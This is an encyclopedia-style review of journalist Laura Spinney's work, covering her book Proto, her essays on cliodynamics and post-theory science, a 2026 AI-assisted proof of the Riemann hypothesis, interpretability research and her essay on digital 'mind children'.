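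Spinney is also careful about how the newcomers came to dominate. Yamnaya men may have been ten centimetres taller than the farmers they met. Around 4,000 years ago, later people of mixed steppe and farmer descent, not the Yamnaya themselves, replaced about 90 per cent of Britain's population. Spinney reports that infectious disease, rather than conquest, might have been the cause, as smallpox was for many Native Americans. This remains a hypothesis, because finding a microbe's DNA in a skeleton does not show how many people it killed. She returned to the subject in an October 2025 article, "How disease shaped humanity's past".

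### Reception

The Guardian, the New Statesman, Prospect and the bookseller Waterstones all chose *Proto* as one of their best books of 2025, according to William Collins, its British publisher. Abulafia called it "lively and fascinating". Andrew Robinson, who reviewed it alongside Mallory's book in Nature, also thought it lively, but warned readers not to expect a settled answer about the languages' origin. Mallory lists 176 people who proposed homelands between 1686 and 2024, in places as far apart as the polar regions. Victor Mair, who worked for decades at archaeological sites in the part of China where Tocharian manuscripts have survived, relayed Robinson's verdict in the Language Log post *The burgeoning of Indo-European and the withering of many other languages* and called the review "entertaining" and "edifying". He did not assess Spinney's account himself.

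Some readers found *Proto* hard going. One reviewer, quoted on Book Marks, said the chapters move back and forth in time and make it easy to lose the thread among Hittites, Hattians and Hurrians. The same reviewer praised Spinney for presenting a vast amount of scholarship "concisely and accurately".

Robert Cerantonio, who specialises in historical linguistics, disagreed about the book's accuracy. He wrote in ArtsHub's *Book review* that it has recurring factual errors, especially about linguistics, and is difficult to recommend as a serious introduction, though he admired the passages on plague and population change. The charge of error is the most damaging criticism of the book, but readers cannot check it because he gives no examples. The review *Proto* in Asian Review of Books was more forgiving, saying that experts might quibble over details but that no book in such a fast-changing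 field can stay entirely correct for long.

The historian and folklorist Francis Young (2026) made a more specific objection in *‘Proto’ by Laura Spinney*. He called the book an excellent survey of what linguistics and genetics can achieve together, but rejected the idea that anyone can recover the religion of the first speakers from their vocabulary. For example, Spinney presents the story of a hero who kills a serpent as probably a tale from the steppe. Young thinks that many societies could have invented it separately, because people everywhere like heroes and many dislike snakes. The Baltic peoples, who also spoke Indo-European languages, venerated snakes, and Young asks why theirs could not have been the original attitude.

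The American philologist Calvert Watkins argued in *How to Kill a Dragon* (1995) that versions of the dragon-slaying myth share wording as well as a plot, with related verbs for the killing in Sanskrit, Greek and other languages. Different peoples are much more likely to invent the same plot independently than the same phrase. Even if the phrase was inherited, though, the religion may not have been. Young points out that Mycenaean Greeks used some of the names of the later Olympian gods, but apparently for different gods with different roles. If names could change their meaning that much within Greece, they are poor evidence for beliefs on the steppe two thousand years earlier.

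Young also wanted more caution about Gimbutas. DNA has supported her view that the languages came from the steppe, as Spinney notes, but not her belief that the newcomers' sky gods replaced a matriarchal religion in Europe. Archaeologists have found no good evidence of such a religion in the decades since she proposed it. Spinney addressed the wider question in an October 2025 article, "Was prehistory a feminist paradise?"

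## Artificial intelligence and scientific theory in her journalism

Spinney came to artificial intelligence through history. In August 2012 Nature published her feature *Human cycles: History as science*, about Peter Turchin of the University of Connecticut, who studied how populations change and had begun to look for similar patterns in history. Turchin named the field cliodynamics, after Clio, the Greek muse of history. He had found peaks of political violence in the United States around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and expected another around 2020.

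Gizmodo presented the feature as news of a method that might predict the future. But the economist Jason Collins, who had heard Turchin speak, wrote in *Cliodynamics and complexity* (2012) that he was fairly sceptical and thought Spinney's article captured some of that scepticism. He quoted her description of the method, which follows four variables: population numbers, social structure, state strength and political instability. Researchers measure each one indirectly. Their measures of social structure include health inequality, which they estimate partly from life expectancies.

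Cliodynamics therefore starts from a theory. Researchers first decide that these four variables matter and that lifespans are a fair measure of one of them, then use the data to test how well the theory fits. The United States did have a turbulent 2020, but a forecast based on three earlier peaks could easily come true by chance. Spinney later linked the scale of that year's protests to the pandemic, which was not one of Turchin's variables.

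She also worked with Turchin. Seshat Databank's *Popular articles* lists a 2017 piece for a BBC history magazine, "Your discipline needs you", under both their names. This co-authorship is relevant to her long Guardian article of November 2019 about the same research, *History as a giant data set*. Her interest seems to have lasted, since she titled a March 2026 article "Le chaos qui vient", which is also the French title of Turchin's book *End Times*.

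Seshat, a database of past societies that Turchin helped to found, shows how a large dataset can mislead. In 2019 its researchers reported in Nature that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had grown large. They retracted the paper in 2021, after critics showed that the result depended on how they had handled missing data. The researchers had assumed that a society lacked this belief when they had no evidence either way, so more data with the same kind of gap would not have helped.

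### The 2022 essay on post-theory science

In *Are we witnessing the dawn of post-theory science?*, Spinney (2022) turned from history to science as a whole. The Observer published the essay on 9 January 2022, almost eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It opens with Newton, who found that force, mass and acceleration were related by F=ma and used the equation to predict how objects behave. Spinney mistakenly calls this, his second law, "the one about gravity". The second law applies to any force, and gravity has a separate law. Her example still works because both laws are short, general and simple enough for a person to understand.

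She contrasts Newton with DeepMind's program AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold was trained on shapes that scientists had worked out by experiment, and it predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It is very accurate, but it gives no rule explaining why a sequence produces its shape. Spinney groups Facebook's predictions of what its users will like with AlphaFold's.

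The idea that science could do without such rules dates back to at least 2008, when Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of Wired, announced "the end of theory". He argued that with enough data "correlation supersedes causation", and that science could advance without models or mechanical explanations. A reader commenting on CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, thought Anderson was partly right. The reader wrote that biologists were already moving from testing hypotheses to collecting everything and looking for patterns, though somebody still had to interpret the patterns.

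The mathematician Yuri Manin answered Anderson in *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse* (2013). The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that can produce them. Newton's laws are like a very short program that calculates the movements of the planets from a long list of measurements. Manin pointed out that computers and search algorithms also rest on a few simple mathematical ideas, so basic theory is unavoidable even when the data are enormous. That is true, but it only shows that data mining needs a theory of computing, whereas Anderson claimed that it doesn't need a theory of proteins or shoppers.

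Spinney thinks Anderson was partly right, because large datasets have revealed more complexity than traditional theories can capture. But she calls his prediction premature and gives three reasons why theory survives.

One problem is that AI makes mistakes. Amazon, for example, built a hiring tool that learned from past applications, most of them from men, and it marked women down. Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science, told Spinney that the data scientists use are badly skewed, since they always collect them with some assumptions in mind. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, replied that people are biased too, in ways that are harder to examine and correct. Dayan has a point, but a program that predicts very well on the kinds of cases scientists have collected can still do badly on the kinds they have neglected. Spinney herself reports that AlphaFold, for example, was at the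 time more reliable for proteins on which some experimental data existed.

Spinney's next reason is that people dislike black boxes and want to know why something happens. She describes work at New York University on detecting cancer from a small part of the raw data in an MRI scan, without producing the full image. Radiologists and patients still wanted the image. She expected the gap between what machines can predict and what people can explain to widen, and asked how much accuracy we would give up to understand why a model gives a particular output.

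Finally, there may still be ordinary theories to find, and finding them takes intuition about which facts to ignore. Newton, for instance, had to ignore air resistance. Spinney qualifies this by noting that DeepMind had just built a program that pointed mathematicians towards new results about knots.

The essay's views on bias come from Leonelli and Dayan, and the idea of the end of theory comes from Anderson. Spinney herself concludes that theory is not dead but changing, "perhaps beyond recognition", and that people can reassure themselves that they are still the ones asking the questions.

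### Is any machine learning free of theory?

The philosopher Mel Andrews criticises the essay by name in *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews 2025), listing Spinney with Anderson among those who think machine learning could retire or displace theorising. Andrews calls such journalists' visions more sensationalist than most working scientists would accept. The criticism is unfair to Spinney's conclusion that theory "isn't dead", but fairer to her description of AlphaFold and Facebook as predicting without theory.

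Andrews argues that no such engine can exist. Machine learning is a form of induction, which means drawing general conclusions from a limited number of cases. Any set of cases fits countless general rules, which lead to different predictions about the next case. A program can choose among them only if somebody builds in an assumption about which rules are more likely. According to Andrews, assumptions enter when researchers define the problem, gather the data, and design, train and test the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which draws on both Andrews and Leonelli, adds that philosophers of science now widely accept that data are never free of theory.

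AlphaFold is a good example of what Andrews means. Its designers made it compare a protein with related proteins in other species, because parts that touch in the folded shape tend to evolve together. They also built facts about geometry into the network. Without that knowledge, AlphaFold would have been much harder to train on the structures then available.

Spinney and Andrews use "theory" differently. Andrews uses the word broadly, for any prior knowledge or concept of the subject. For Spinney, a theory is a general rule that people can understand and that explains past observations and predicts new ones. AlphaFold depends on theory in Andrews's sense but doesn't provide a theory in Spinney's. Her main observation still holds despite the criticism, though "theory-free" was a poor name for it.

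Andrews also shows that journalists did not invent the idea. In 2019 the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard use of machine learning in science as finding hidden patterns in a large dataset, without considering where the data came from or what scientists already knew. Andrews warns that researchers who work this way can mistake a statistical accident for a discovery.

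### The study of risky choices

Spinney's best example of how theory might change comes from Tom Griffiths, a psychologist at Princeton University. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021), his group asked people to choose between pairs of gambles. They used 9,831 pairs, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset, and trained their models on about 9,000 and tested them on the rest.

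In the simplest theory, people choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which is each payoff multiplied by its probability, added together. A 50 per cent chance of $30 has an expected value of $15, so people should prefer it to a certain $10. Many would take the $10. Expected utility theory allows for this by replacing the payoff with its subjective value, since a second $15 may matter less to someone than the first. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people also distort the probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size.

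Peterson and colleagues built these assumptions into neural networks, which searched for the best version of each theory. They also trained a network with no psychological assumptions. The table gives the share of problems in which each model correctly predicted the gamble most people preferred.

| Model | What it assumes | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | People value payoffs subjectively | 81.41% |
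| Prospect theory | They also distort probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | They switch between ways of judging payoffs and probabilities | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Nothing about psychology | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network predicted best but gave little psychological insight by itself, so the researchers looked for the problems on which it did much better than the older theories. Many were choices in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Others were choices between a likely loss and great uncertainty. The researchers guessed from this that people use different strategies for different problems, and built the mixture model to test the idea.

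Spinney accurately reported this as a case of a neural network showing where prospect theory fails, but her outlook for future discoveries was more pessimistic than the one in the study. She described the result as something like a branching tree of "if… then" rules that is hard to express in mathematics or words, and she expected further discoveries to be even harder to explain. Yet most of the mixture model is easy to describe. It has two ways of valuing payoffs, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two ways of treating probabilities, one of which exaggerates small ones. It is harder to describe when people switch between them, because the model uses neural networks to determine this.

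The study also quantifies the trade-off that worried her. By this measure, the researchers gave up less than one percentage point of accuracy for a model they could mostly understand. The loss may be much larger in other fields, because choices between two gambles are very simple compared with proteins. Peterson and colleagues expect theories of behaviour to become more complex as datasets grow. They found that theories devised by people did better than machine learning on datasets as small as those in earlier research, but worse on large ones.

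The network found the weak spots, but people guessed the explanation and chose the older theories that went into it. The NOMIS Foundation, which helped pay for the study, quotes an exaggerated comment that researchers can now have the task of theory generation "outsourced to powerful machine-learning algorithms".

Griffiths's project has continued in the same direction. The NOMIS Foundation's *The Computer Science of Human Decisions* describes a later model that captures human behaviour across many kinds of task. It includes a case study in which researchers used the model to develop a psychological theory.

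### Her claims after the Riemann proof

Spinney's reassurance that people still ask the questions faced a hard test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In July, forecasters still expected a solution in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

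Alpöge chose this question himself, having secretly planned since his student days to work on it one day. He also guided the approach by looking for a way to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. But he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, among other things, how many times to repeat a central step of the argument, and Alpöge expects the number to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

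Spinney's conclusion is still true, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2022. Mathematicians had been asking this question for more than 160 years without finding an answer, and much of the intuition that led to one came from Claude.

The proof also doesn't fit neatly into her contrast between theory and black box. Unlike AlphaFold, which gives an answer without reasons, a proof consists entirely of reasons. This one is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four such checks, all without errors. But TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called the proof unreadable to humans, and Alpöge admits he released it before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. So mathematicians can be certain that the hypothesis is true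 without yet understanding why.

They were not content with that, which is good evidence for Spinney's claim that people want explanations. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide. He had a 164-page draft the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that. The guide is unfinished and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright, but it suggests that AI may help narrow the gap in understanding that Spinney expected to widen.

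### Explaining the networks themselves

Spinney's prediction has held up better for neural networks. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to work out fully how they function by breaking them down into parts that people can understand. The team now gives priority to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) describes a similar change that a Google DeepMind team had made a year earlier.

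Part of the reason is that newer models are harder to follow. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can check it for problems. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's latest models is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, is more optimistic. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same unit, or neuron, partly because one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes this to ordinary design faults instead. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer made sense, but at least 99 per cent did after standard improvements to the design. Cammarata calls this explanation a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds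 to only begins to explain what billions of them do together.

Spinney's essay also conflates the question of why a program gives a certain answer with the question of why the world is that way. Researchers might trace every step by which AlphaFold reaches a shape and still not know what makes the protein fold, or they might find a good theory of folding by other means and still not understand AlphaFold. Interpretability research directly addresses only the first question. The Princeton psychologists made progress on the second by studying where their unconstrained network's predictions differed from those of older theories, without explaining the network itself.

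### Digital offspring

Spinney (2026) discussed the idea that machines could be humanity's descendants in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, an essay published in The Guardian on 31 May 2026. It begins at a dinner party in Silicon Valley, where the host told the guests, who all worked in AI, that they were "the last generation of humans who will need to think about procreating biologically". The host thought future people would upload their consciousness to computers.

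It is a good story but weak evidence. Spinney got it from a European researcher who was there and paraphrased the host from memory, and she names neither of them. It shows that someone in the industry probably talks like this, but not how many people agree.

The host's remark also mixes up two ideas. Uploading would mean copying an existing person's mind into a computer, which nobody has done. If it worked, it would be a way to go on living rather than to have children. The phrase "mind children" comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used it in 1988 for intelligent machines that people would build and that would then outgrow them. Moravec also described a form of uploading, in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, one layer at a time. But his mind children could exist even if that operation were impossible.

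Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has studied the idea for decades, claims in the essay that such descendants are inevitable. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he argued that if a mind could run on a computer, people could copy it cheaply and in huge numbers, and the copies would soon do most of the world's work. This is a serious argument about what competition would do once the technology existed, but a weaker argument that nobody could prevent it. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, apparently with success, though there was far less money to be made from human clones than there is from AI.

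Angela Aristidou of University College London, who studies how organisations use AI, is more worried. She fears that the digital will become a substitute for the human, and that society will divide into two tiers. Either could happen without anyone ever uploading a mind, if a technology is attractive enough to replace human relationships or too expensive for some people.

Spinney doesn't say outright which of them is right. Her ironic ending suggests that she doesn't share the dinner host's enthusiasm, but it isn't a firm prediction.

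The essay's claim that nobody is discussing humanity's possible end is plainly too strong. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They had a disaster in mind, whereas the dinner host was looking forward to the change, so Spinney may have meant only that nobody discusses a planned or welcome end. But people were discussing that too. In July 2025, ten months before her essay came out, the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the idea that digital beings should replace humanity. Moravec had raised it in the 1980s. He expected people to fade away like elderly parents once their mind children had grown up, and he didn't think this was anything to regret.
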